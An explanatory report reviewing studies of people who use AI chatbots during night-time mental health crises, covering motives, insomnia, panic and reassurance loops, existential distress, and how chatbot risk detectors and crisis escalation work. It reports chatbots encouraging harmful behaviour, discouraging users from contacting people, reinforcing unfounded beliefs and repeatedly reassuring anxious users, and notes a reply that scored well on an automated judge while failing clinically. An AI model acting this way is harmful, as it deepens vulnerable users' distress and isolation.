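The sample probably makes chatbots look more helpful than they are. Everyone in it had used one in a crisis, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Someone who tried a chatbot once, got a useless answer and closed the app would have less reason to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Readers of a mental health charity's newsletter are also presumably more willing than most people to seek help, so more of them may have gone on to contact someone. The helpline callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed were a similarly favourable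 sample.

Respondents wrote from memory, sometimes about events more than six months old, and Ajmani and colleagues did not ask for transcripts, in order to protect respondents' privacy. The accounts can show that someone felt heard, but not whether the chatbot missed a sign of danger.

The accounts also come only from survivors, so a survey of this kind cannot show how often such conversations end in a death. It could not include, for example, a 29-year-old woman whose death NPR reported. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

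Even if these 53 people were a random sample of people who use chatbots in a crisis, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The absence of helpline calls is also weaker evidence than it looks. If one in 18 such people called a helpline afterwards, a group of 53 would still contain no callers about 5% of the time. And the respondents avoided helplines to begin with. More than half had never tried one, and only three of the roughly 25 who had tried one said they would often or always turn to one.

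Despite its title, the study provides little information about the night, and its questionnaire didn't ask what time the crisis happened. Ajmani and colleagues cite Tubbs and colleagues for the claim that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., but that analysis measured suicide deaths per waking person, not attempts.

### Burden, judgement and cost

People in worse distress seem more likely to turn to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had.

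*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the group that most closely matches Ajmani's. The 202 participants were American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had had suicidal thoughts or other mental health problems in the past year. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and all participants chose their reasons for using a chatbot from a list based mostly on what people had written on Reddit.

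| Reason for using a chatbot | Ajmani and colleagues: 53 people, in their own words | Varadarajan and colleagues: 202 people, from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry anyone | 26% | 62.4% |
| Fear of judgement | 33% | 53.0% (or of being misunderstood) |
| Nobody to talk to | 32% (no professional or peer at the time) | 40.1% (no one they trusted) |
| Professional help cost too much | No separate figure | 30.7% |
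| Professional help not available soon enough | No separate figure | 29.2% |
| Problem didn't seem serious enough for a professional | No separate figure | 27.7% |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | No separate figure | 21.3% |

People tick more reasons on a list than they think to write down, so the percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable. But both groups often held back because of how other people might react. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked for the most important reason, 49.0% chose one that concerned other people and 18.8% chose the cost or delay of professional help.

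That gap exists partly because the list had four reasons about other people and only two about cost or delay. One of the four, "No one I trusted was available in that moment", describes a lack of access at 3 a.m. more than a fear of disclosure, so the survey probably understates how much availability matters at night.

Cost may also have mattered less because 71.3% of the participants were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Some feared how people would respond, and cheaper therapy wouldn't remove that fear. One person worried that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital.

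The best evidence on motives outside the United States comes from a November 2025 Leiden University survey of 4,641 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,343 of them had used a chatbot for emotional support. These users rated round-the-clock availability highest among the benefits (4.26 out of 5), slightly ahead of low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.10). Most were probably not in crisis. Nearly half (49.4%) used chatbots to manage stress and anxiety, but 44.9% said they were experimenting out of curiosity.

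Across the seven countries together, chatbot users placed themselves higher on the social ladder than non-users did. We would expect the reverse if people turned to chatbots mainly because they couldn't afford therapy. In the United States, however, people of lower status were more common among users than among non-users, which fits the low incomes in Ajmani's sample and the high price of American care. In most places, people of higher status may simply take up new technology sooner.

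Use ranged from about 20% in France and 21% in the Netherlands to 59% in Britain. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that stigma and long waits for the National Health Service might explain the British figure, but they measured neither. That figure is also uncertain. The Irish Times' *‘It’s just there on your phone’* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people for the charity Mental Health UK in which 37% of British adults had tried chatbots for conversations about mental health or wellbeing.

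After the Leiden team accounted for age, social status, religion and other personal differences, a user's country explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in how people rated chatbots' benefits, how much they trusted them and how willingly they used them. Cultural differences within a country may matter more than those between the seven countries studied. Heike Schmidt-Felzmann, a therapist and ethics researcher in Galway, told The Irish Times that Irish therapists are nearly all white, female and middle-class, and that clients from other backgrounds often feel they must educate the therapist. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an advocate for Asian American and Pacific Islander communities who called starting a conversation about mental health a "very brave major step".

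All seven countries are Western and fairly rich. In countries where suicide attempts are illegal, fear of telling a professional could be a much stronger reason to choose a chatbot, but none of these surveys tested that.

### Helpful in general, less so in a crisis

Most surveys of users support Ajmani's finding that people are satisfied. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues surveyed 270 people in 29 countries in April 2024. Nearly three quarters rated ChatGPT helpful or very helpful for emotional and mental health support, and only one person said it didn't help at all. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had used it for this purpose only once or twice, so people who tried it and gave up were mostly missing.

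*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of first-time visitors to a German hospital's psychotherapy outpatient unit. Between October 2025 and March 2026, patients were given a questionnaire regardless of their views on AI. Of the 812 who answered the main question, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had used one in a personal crisis, and 82 of those (68%) said it hadn't helped. Yet users generally rated their overall experience of chatbots positively.

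So people may like chatbots for everyday support and still find them little use in a crisis. Part of the contrast with Ajmani's satisfied respondents could come from who took part, since a clinic is less likely to see people whose chatbot conversations went well enough that they never sought therapy. Diel and colleagues also left "crisis" undefined and let respondents answer only "helpful" or "not helpful", so a mildly useful conversation could have been rated either way. Even so, their sample is better for judging satisfaction, because they didn't recruit people for having used a chatbot.

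In their American survey, Varadarajan and colleagues found that 74.8% of participants often or very often found their conversations helpful or relieving, while 3.0% often or very often found them harmful. Of the 107 participants who considered staying safe from urges to harm themselves very or extremely important, 65 (61%) said a chatbot helped with this often or almost every time.

People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as everyone else, but more harm. Among participants with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44.1% of the rest. A single incident in the past year was enough to count, and people with more severe problems may have raised riskier subjects, so the difference doesn't prove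 that chatbots responded worse to them.

In the same survey, participants whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report getting in touch with someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0, where 1 means no link). Suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09). This is consistent with the lack of helpline calls in Ajmani's study and with Gould's finding that referrals made no measurable difference to callers' outcomes.

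The link with friends could run the other way. Someone who mentions a kind sister during the conversation gives the chatbot a person to suggest contacting, and was probably more likely to call her anyway. Existing relationships clearly matter, since the strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already being in therapy. Some of the 20% in Ajmani's study who sought professional care were presumably returning to a professional they already knew.

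### Filling a gap or replacing people

Ajmani's respondents rated their friends and family as fairly available in a crisis, though less so than chatbots. Only 7.5% had never tried turning to friends, and 15.1% had never tried family. The ratings covered crises in general, and a friend who is usually available may be asleep at 3 a.m., so they don't show that chatbots are taking the place of people who would have helped at night.

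People in crisis may also have someone available whom they don't feel able to tell. In the American survey, 62.4% of participants wanted to avoid burdening others, while only 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to. So at least 22% of participants, or about 45 people, must have had someone they trusted and still kept quiet, at least sometimes, to avoid burdening others. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a gap in disclosure rather than access.

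ChatGPT filled a gap for one woman interviewed by The Irish Times, while for another it replaced at least one conversation she could have had with her husband. Both names are changed. "Jessica" had a newborn baby and an estranged father who was dying. Her therapist wasn't available, and her feelings often overwhelmed her late at night, when she was alone. ChatGPT helped her separate grief from anger, and she found it easier afterwards to explain her feelings to the people around her. "Kate", who was dealing with bullying at work, put her distress into ChatGPT "instead of me coming home and bombarding him", though she also told her therapist how things had turned out.

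Most participants in a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, whether or not they were receiving professional care, said AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought from a person. AI was the only source of support for 16.3% of participants, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether they had withdrawn from others because of the chatbot or were already alone before they started using it.

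When people turn to a chatbot because they fear being a burden, there is reason to worry even if the chatbot is kind and useful. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Someone who tells only a chatbot never finds out that a friend would have been glad to listen, so the fear remains. Kelly Ziemer, a psychotherapist quoted in Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* (2026), similarly says that people who work through their feelings mainly with a chatbot may never learn to have difficult conversations.

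However, the experiments didn't involve people in crisis, and some fears are justified. The respondent in a homophobic town may have been right not to tell anyone nearby. For people in that position, a chatbot may be safer than the friends and relatives who are awake.

The risk that a chatbot will replace human contact is probably smallest in the middle of the night, when many users would otherwise have contacted nobody. It is probably larger the next day, when they could reach a friend or therapist but the urgency has passed. Some users never mention the conversation. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who had used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 111 who were in psychological treatment at the time, 71 had not told their therapist about it.

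## Insomnia, panic and fear of death: what each does to the conversation

Few of the people who described a crisis to Ajmani and colleagues were actively suicidal. Someone typing at 3 a.m. may simply be unable to sleep, may have a pounding heart and think they are dying, or may have begun to wonder whether life has any point. A reply that helps with one of these states can make another worse. Patient, detailed answers may comfort someone who is grieving, but they can keep a sleepless person awake and give someone with health anxiety a reason to ask again.

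### Why a long chat can make insomnia worse

Insomnia often outlasts whatever started it. Someone might sleep badly for a week because of a deadline, then start to worry about sleep itself. In bed they check the clock and count the hours left before the alarm. The worry speeds up their heartbeat, tenses their muscles and makes them more alert, so they stay awake longer, which seems to confirm the worry. After enough nights like this, they come to associate the bed with being awake, and can go from nodding off on the sofa to wide awake within a minute of lying down in bed.

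Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I) is the recommended first treatment, but few patients can get it, according to *The Effectiveness of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Treat Insomnia Disorder* (Prather, Krystal and colleagues, 2025). One of its main methods, stimulus control, keeps the bed for sleep. The person goes to bed only when sleepy. If they are still awake after about 20 minutes, they get up, do something quiet in dim light and go back when sleepy, as many times as it takes. They get up at the same time every morning, however bad the night was. Therapists usually combine this with sleep restriction, which cuts time in bed to roughly the hours the person actually sleeps, and with work on beliefs such as "if I don't sleep tonight, tomorrow is ruined".

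A long chatbot conversation in bed breaks the rule against lying there awake. The person spends an hour doing something absorbing, and each reply gives them something new to respond to. Talking about sleep doesn't help. Asking at 3 a.m. how much damage four hours' sleep does to the heart keeps the person's attention on lost sleep, just as watching the clock does.

A short guided exercise is less of a problem, because the person only has to listen and relax, and it ends after a few minutes. *Voice-Activated Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, a randomised trial, used a smart speaker that taught CBT-I and offered relaxation content after a set of nightly questions, so people didn't need to pick up a phone. A strict therapist would still want someone who has been awake for half an hour to get out of bed first. For that person, the most useful chatbot reply is probably two sentences telling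 them to get up and sit somewhere dim until they feel sleepy, and to leave the phone where it is.

### Trials of insomnia chatbots

Chatbots can also deliver insomnia therapy as a course. One example is Master Sleep, a Cantonese chatbot described in *Predicting adherence to fully-automated, chatbot-delivered digital cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*. It collects a daily sleep diary and teaches four weekly modules, the first on how sleep works, the second on stimulus control and sleep restriction, the third on worry, and the fourth on relaxation. Its replies come from a fixed set, and each new module opens only when the user has finished the previous one.

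A newer design uses a language model as the therapist. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a CBT-I manual and had it exchange texts for two weeks with American adults who slept badly. For safety reasons they left out sleep restriction, and they read the conversations every day. Participants spent an average of 58 minutes in total with the chatbot. At the end, they reported sleeping 1.4 hours longer a night and falling asleep 31 minutes sooner, and their insomnia scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 28-point scale.

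There are good reasons to doubt such large gains from an hour of texting. The study had no comparison group, and people who join a sleep study when they are sleeping badly tend to improve anyway. Only 42 of the 107 adults who enrolled were in the final analysis. If the other 65 gained nothing, the average gain in sleep falls from 1.4 hours to about 33 minutes.

The sleep questionnaire also asks about the past month, but participants had used the chatbot for only two weeks. If their answers were literally accurate, an average gain of 1.4 hours a night over the month would mean they slept 2.8 hours more a night during those two weeks. They more likely answered from a general sense that things were better.

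In a 2024 randomised trial, *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, people who received digital CBT-I improved more than people who received sleep-hygiene advice. Adding coaching, from a chatbot or a human, made no significant difference to their insomnia, though it improved some measures of how well they kept to the programme. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the therapy itself.

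*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a 2026 trial, compared two chatbots with a waiting list among people with tinnitus, a ringing in the ears that can disturb sleep. Over two months, insomnia scores fell by 2.6 points with Tinnibot, which is designed for tinnitus, and by 0.9 with Woebot, a general therapy chatbot. Scores in the waiting-list group rose by 0.5. Only Tinnibot's change was statistically significant, but its users started with slightly higher scores, which left them more room to improve.

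*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* found only two sleep studies, neither randomised. One showed a 3% improvement in sleep quality after a week, and the other no effect after four weeks.

A trial listed in Tundra Space's *Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia (CBT-I)* gives 168 people aged 18 to 25 a CBT-I app, some with an AI chatbot and some without. It was due to finish in August 2026 and should provide more evidence on what the conversation adds.

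Some developers want more conversation in insomnia therapy. *SleepPathfinder* (Roh, Yoon and Oh, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks Socratic questions so that users work out for themselves why the rules of CBT-I make sense. The study examined whether people could and would use the chatbot, but did not test its effect on sleep. Such questions might help someone keep to the programme if they come in the afternoon, but at 3 a.m. they give the user another reason to stay awake.

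None of these trials tests the most common practice, opening a general-purpose chatbot in bed. The figures in circulation on this come from a survey by Amerisleep, a mattress company. According to ConsumerAffairs, the company surveyed 1,003 Americans in March 2026, 127 of whom regularly used AI chatbots in the hour before bed. The chatbot users reported taking 34 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 27 for social media users and 22 for people who cut down on screens before bed.

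This doesn't show that chatbots delay sleep. People who limit screens at bedtime are probably careful about sleep in other ways, and people who lie awake have more time to talk to a chatbot. The gap between chatbots and social media is only seven minutes, and it is based on people's own guesses about how long they took to fall asleep.

### How reassurance keeps a fear alive

A panic attack is a sudden surge of intense fear that peaks within minutes, often with a racing heart, breathlessness and a conviction that one is about to die. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) cites figures showing that 13.2% of people across 25 countries have had at least one. Health anxiety is a slower, persistent fear of being seriously ill. At night, people experiencing either one tend to ask a chatbot whether they are all right.

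Suppose a man lying in bed feels his heart skip a beat and fears he is having a heart attack. He describes the feeling to a chatbot, which correctly tells him that skipped beats are common and usually harmless, and he feels better. A few minutes later he wonders whether he described it properly, or whether he is an exception, so the fear returns and he asks again. Panic makes this worse because fear speeds up the heart, which then seems like new evidence of danger.

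The chatbot's answers may be right every time and still strengthen the user's fear. He feels relieved and learns that the thought was dangerous enough to need checking, and that checking made him safe. He never finds out that the fear would have faded by itself. No answer can rule out the danger either, since nobody can prove that his heart will be fine for the rest of the night.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test case about a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment to have it examined. She says that reassurance "helps for maybe twelve minutes". At that rate, she would need it 15 times between midnight and 3 a.m. A chatbot can respond just as kindly each time, whereas a friend would get tired or suggest doing something else.

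*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) found this pattern among people with obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive repeated acts meant to relieve them. Barkhuff analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from an OCD forum. In 31 of them, people described using AI for a compulsion: seeking reassurance, confessing, or having it make decisions for them. Many knew they were doing this and asked how to stop. One explained that Google also gives reassurance but is less specific than ChatGPT.

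Another poster now asked ChatGPT these questions instead of asking friends, and thought the friends took the change as a sign of improvement. Relatives of people with OCD often get drawn into answering such questions, and therapists work with families to reduce this. When the person asks a chatbot instead, nobody notices that the questions are continuing.

Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and coded them alone, so the study can't show how common any of this is. People who are struggling also have more reason to post. One poster, though, wrote that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral.

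### Three years of panic with ChatGPT

Panic attacks are hard to study as they happen. Pan and colleagues cite a project that monitored 43 patients for 1,960 hours and recorded only 13 attacks. For their own study, the first author, a researcher in his twenties with panic disorder, reviewed his own records from 2023 to 2026, which covered 43 episodes and 87 conversations with ChatGPT.

The clearest case of the loop began when he felt dizzy and measured his blood pressure, which was high. ChatGPT told him that the reading alone did not mean an emergency. He measured again, and it warned him against checking just to see the reading fall. He kept measuring for half an hour, until he reported that the reading was "finally" normal. ChatGPT responded to the word "finally" and told him to stop there. He mentioned only then that he had taken more than 30 readings. A chatbot can't detect repeated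 checking unless the user reports it, whereas a friend in the room would have seen it. The records don't show whether he stopped.

Setting an end point did not always work. On another occasion, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within certain limits for two or three days. He immediately asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him new criteria for judging it.

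Some of the answers did lasting good. During one attack his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He remembered this in later attacks, and after autumn 2025 the numbness no longer troubled him. He had learned something new that he could use without asking again, whereas hearing the same explanation repeatedly would have been only reassurance.

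Even that conversation included a breathing technique that current first-aid guidance advises against. A frightened person is unlikely to notice one bad instruction among several good ones.

In another attack, ChatGPT suggested breathing out more slowly. He understood the instruction but replied that he couldn't control his breathing at all. When he later took his prescribed medication, ChatGPT listed its serious side effects, which gave him new symptoms to watch for after his panic had begun to ease.

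His friends and family instead reminded him that he had been through this before, talked about something else and told him to take off his watch. In later years he called them much less often during attacks and tried ChatGPT first, though he stayed in touch with them and with his counsellor. He saw the change as progress, but the counsellor worried that a chatbot would agree with him too readily and that relying on it could lead him to withdraw from people.

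The study covers one patient, who coded all the conversations himself and had doctors, medication and measuring devices that many people lack. ChatGPT also changed several times over the three years. The study is best read as a detailed picture of how the loop works in practice and as a source of ideas to test. One such idea is that a chatbot should not routinely end its answers by asking for another symptom or reading.

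### Helping a person tolerate not knowing

Clinicians try to break the loop by leaving the question open. In exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment for OCD, the person lets the frightening thought come without doing what usually relieves it. The fear rises, then falls without an answer. The support-group leader who warned Ajmani and colleagues about reassurance seeking said a more helpful reply from ChatGPT would be "it's OK to not know. Sit with that uncertainty."

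For the man with the skipped heartbeat, this might mean answering his question properly once and including the signs that would call for urgent help. If he asks again with nothing new to report, the chatbot could point out that he has asked before, say that another answer would probably help for only a few minutes, and offer to talk about something else while the fear passes. It should not tell him "you are definitely fine", because it can't be certain of that and would be reassuring him yet again.

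Chatbots don't reliably withhold reassurance. One person in Barkhuff's sample found ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said AI had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline questions a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have gone on for hours.

But a flat refusal is also risky. One poster turned to AI while spiraling because they feared they might hurt themselves without some reassurance. Someone in that state needs the chatbot to keep talking to them, even if it stops answering the question.

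Withholding advice isn't enough either. In the case of the teacher with the lump, an AI judge scored how well two models refrained from giving advice she hadn't asked for. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 and the newer GPT-5 scored 4.5. Yet GPT-4.1's reply agreed that sometimes the best we can do is keep repeating kind, true things to ourselves. It gave her the company she wanted but did nothing to interrupt the loop. This was a single invented case, and OpenAI has since replaced both models, but it shows that a reply can score well on a test even when a clinician would question it.

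Alarming answers also keep the loop going. *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice from AI, cites research in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Adding "see a doctor to rule out something serious" to every answer protects the company that runs the chatbot, but it can restart the loop for the people most likely to ask.

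### When the fear is justified

A man who reports a skipped heartbeat is sometimes having a heart attack. Panic and heart disease can both cause chest pain, breathlessness and a racing heart. Doctors therefore rule out immediate physical danger before they treat such symptoms as panic, but a chatbot cannot examine anyone.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people describe a racing heart and a tight chest to a chatbot one night, and 10 of them have a medical emergency. If the chatbot reassures them all, it is right 99% of the time, but its 10 mistakes could be fatal. It could avoid those mistakes by sending everyone to hospital, but it would then be confirming the fears of 990 people who have no emergency. People who panic often would get this advice several times a month and might stop believing it.

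The psychiatrist Pan and colleagues consulted said that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely had to consider age, existing illness and especially the risk of heart disease first. The patient in the study was young, and doctors had examined him many times. The same calming reply could be dangerous for a 60-year-old smoker having the symptoms for the first time.

Pan and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's replies by their main purpose and counted each change from one purpose to another. ChatGPT moved from checking for danger to reassurance 27 times, and from reassurance to checking for danger only three times, which may be a cause for concern. It is often reasonable to ask about warning signs first and reassure afterwards, but symptoms can change after the reassuring reply, and then someone needs to ask again.

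ChatGPT did sometimes change its approach. During the attack in which the patient couldn't slow his breathing, he went on to report high blood pressure and feeling faint when he stood up. ChatGPT told him to call someone and seek emergency care. His records show that he took his prescribed medication and did not go to hospital, but they don't give a reason.

A workable rule is to treat new symptoms and familiar ones differently. Severe chest pain, fainting, weakness on one side of the body or trouble speaking warrant an immediate emergency call, whatever the person's history of anxiety. Symptoms that feel unlike previous attacks and don't settle also warrant one. When a doctor has already checked the same symptoms and nothing has changed, another round of questions is more likely to do harm. A chatbot can apply this rule only if it knows the person's history, but many people open a new conversation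 each time.

### Existential distress

Existential distress is suffering about the basic facts of life, above all that we will die and that life may have no purpose. It can follow a diagnosis or a death, accompany depression, or affect a healthy person who has been awake too long. It may explain some of the late-night rise in philosophical questions to Copilot.

Research on how chatbots answer such questions is thin, so the best guide is therapy designed for other situations. Cognitive behavioural therapists often treat a strong fear of death like other fears, by having the person gradually face the thoughts and reminders they avoid. Meaning-centred psychotherapy, which the psychiatrist William Breitbart and his colleagues developed for people with advanced cancer, builds on the ideas of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps. Patients look for meaning in their own history,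 in what they do or make, in love, beauty and humour, and in how they face what they can't change, rather than having the therapist tell them what life means.

*Final Happiness* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI, with an interview script for people who are dying and lonely. The script starts with good memories, so that the person enters the conversation as more than a patient, and then covers the roles they have cherished and the decisions that changed their lives. The AI then asks what exactly they fear, because a vague dread may turn out to be a fear of pain or of leaving someone behind. It also asks what still gives their life meaning. Moving from a general dread to a particular fear would also suit a person typing at 3 a.m., though they haven't agreed to an interview about their life.

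A question about meaning can also be part of the reassurance loop. Of the 35 posts in which Barkhuff found obsessions about AI, 16 involved existential ones, such as a fear that AI would destroy the world or copy everything that makes us human. For someone with such obsessions, a thoughtful answer about the value of human life relieves the doubt for a while before it returns.

### "What is the point of any of this?"

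Suppose a user with no previous messages writes at 3 a.m., "what is the point of any of this?" A chatbot could treat this as a philosophical question, perhaps discussing Camus and Buddhism. It could immediately show a helpline number. Or it could write something like, "That's a heavy question to be alone with at this hour. Has something happened, or has it been building up for a while?"

The best choice depends on what the person means, which isn't clear from the message alone. The comparison below is inferred from the therapies and accounts described above, not from a trial.

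| What may lie behind the message | Philosophical answer | Immediate helpline card | Asking what is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeplessness and brooding | Interesting, and likely to keep the person awake | Seems out of place | Takes one exchange to find out, and the subject can wait until morning |
| Grief or exhaustion | Leaves out what has happened | Offers a human listener, but can feel like a brush-off | Lets the person talk about the loss |
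| Suicidal thoughts | Can turn into a debate about whether life is worth living | Gives the number at once | Delays the number slightly, but leads to a direct question about suicide |
| Obsessive doubt about meaning | Works as reassurance and invites the next question | Doesn't address the doubt | Useful once, then becomes part of the loop |

Opening with philosophy is the riskiest reply, because it treats the message as a topic for discussion before it is clear whether it is a cry for help. Some people do want to talk about Camus at 3 a.m. and would find questions about their feelings patronising, but they can say so in their next message, and little is lost. Long metaphysical conversations also risk feeding delusional beliefs in some users.

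A helpline card may be worth showing immediately because the person might close the app before sending a second message. If they are suicidal, the number would then be the only help they received. But Ajmani and colleagues found that people may ignore a helpline suggestion or find it frustrating. Showing a card in reply to an ambiguous first message may also teach the person that if they are honest, they will be given a phone number. One compromise is to ask the question and add a single line that gives the number and says people are available to talk right now.

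Asking is therefore the best opening for most people, provided the chatbot acts on the answer. If someone writes that they don't see a reason to be here any more, the chatbot should reply by asking plainly whether they are thinking about suicide. The question may be welcome, because a clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people often think about suicide and about getting help at the same time.

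If the person writes that their father died in March and the nights are the worst part, the chatbot can ask about him. If they say they have asked the same question every night for a month and no answer comforts them for long, more discussion of meaning is unlikely to help, and the chatbot could say so.

If the user is just tired and gloomy, the chatbot can truthfully say that mood tends to be lowest at this hour and that the question will still be there after some sleep. It should then let the conversation end. However, *DIAL* (2025), which describes a way of testing chatbots on simulated users, counts "not knowing what life means" as a sign of distress. It also counts it as a failure if the chatbot replies coldly or too briefly, or wraps up when the user wants to continue. That standard is sensible for someone who has just mentioned a death. But someone who can't stop asking the same question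 will always want to continue, so a chatbot that met the standard perfectly would keep answering all night.

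## How a chatbot detects that a user may be in danger

A chatbot must detect that a message is bleak before it can ask what lies behind it. Developers train the chatbot's language model, which writes its replies, to recognise distress. Many also run a risk detector, a separate classifier that checks conversations for signs that a user is in danger of self-harm and can trigger its own response.

### Two systems reading the same message

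Anthropic shapes Claude's judgement with standing instructions and with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate replies during training. Judgement of this kind usually produces no risk score to check and shows only in the reply, when the model asks about suicide or suggests a helpline. A separate, smaller AI model scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of risk and triggers the helpline banner.

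*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash, gives the most detailed public account of a detector in use. Ash's detector works in two stages. A fast model turns the user's text into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate danger, even though this produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the false alarms. Neither stage has access to what the chat model is writing.

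That separation helps because the two systems can fail on different conversations. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, audited 20,000 real sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Another language model picked out 800 sessions with possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, of which the live detector had already caught 456. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the detector had missed, but the chat model had given the user crisis resources in 77 of them.

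The clinicians didn't review the 456 flagged cases. If all of them were genuine, the detector caught 85% of the genuine cases in this group (456 of 536), and if some were false alarms, it caught a smaller share.

### What a flag sets off

A chatbot must distinguish levels of risk to respond differently to low mood and to danger. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels in Google's Gemini. If a user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. If the conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini offers one-touch access to a helpline and keeps it on screen for the rest of the conversation.

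OpenAI passes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a safer model, though heise notes in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it isn't clear how sensitive a topic must be. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a flag for a "serious safety concern" can also lead to human review and a message to someone the user chose in advance.

Smaller services have tried other responses. Ash shows a banner and monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns. The student chatbot that Pinna and colleagues tested stopped generating replies and displayed an emergency message prepared with university counsellors. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the health company Sword Health that gives the chat model instructions for handling the danger and lets it keep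 writing its own replies. In simulated conversations, these instructions raised GPT-5-chat's estimated chance of giving a proper safety response from 63% to 89%.

| | What the system looks for | What a flag can set off | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Suicide, self-harm and harm to others, including signs that build up over time | Safer model, helplines, human review in serious cases | Thresholds, detector error rates, how long safety notes last |
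| Claude | Suicidal thoughts, worry about someone else, fiction centred on suicide or self-harm | Banner with local helplines | Thresholds, detector error rates, whether earlier chats count |
| Gemini | Need for mental health information; possible suicide or self-harm crisis | Help panel; one-touch helpline access | How detection works, thresholds, error rates |
| Ash | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Banner, closer checks on replies | The detector's code |

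Anthropic publishes percentages, such as 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on clearly risky messages, but they measure how well Claude replied, not how often the banner appeared when it should have. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, raised the same issue about Google, asking who decides when the crisis panel appears and how.

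Comparable accounts from the makers of companion apps are surprisingly hard to find. California law already requires these companies to maintain a protocol for suicidal users and publish details of it, according to a state Assembly bill analysis. However, a published protocol can still omit how often the detector is wrong.

### What carries over from earlier messages

Asking how to find a new home for a dog is ordinary, but it may be a warning sign if the same person wrote an hour earlier that they couldn't go on. A detector that reads one message at a time will miss the connection, and so will one that reads a whole conversation if the earlier message was in another chat.

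OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for the purpose writes them, and ChatGPT can draw on them in a later chat if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long, or how strong a warning sign must be before the model writes a note.

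In tests designed to be difficult, OpenAI's updates increased the rate of safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many responses remained unsafe. A 50% increase could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. Such mistakes could make an innocent question look dangerous days later.

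Sword Health's detector processes all the earlier messages again whenever a new one arrives. It flagged 92% of the risky conversations at some point, but only 57% of the individual messages that clinicians marked as risky. In 35% of the risky conversations, its first flag came at least one turn after the clinicians' first mark. Clinicians also disagreed with each other about when the danger began, which accounts for part of this gap. When a user is in real danger, each turn of delay means another reply written without the safety instructions.

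### Why most alarms can be false

When danger is rare, a detector can classify nearly everyone correctly even though most of its alarms are false. Its sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it does not flag.
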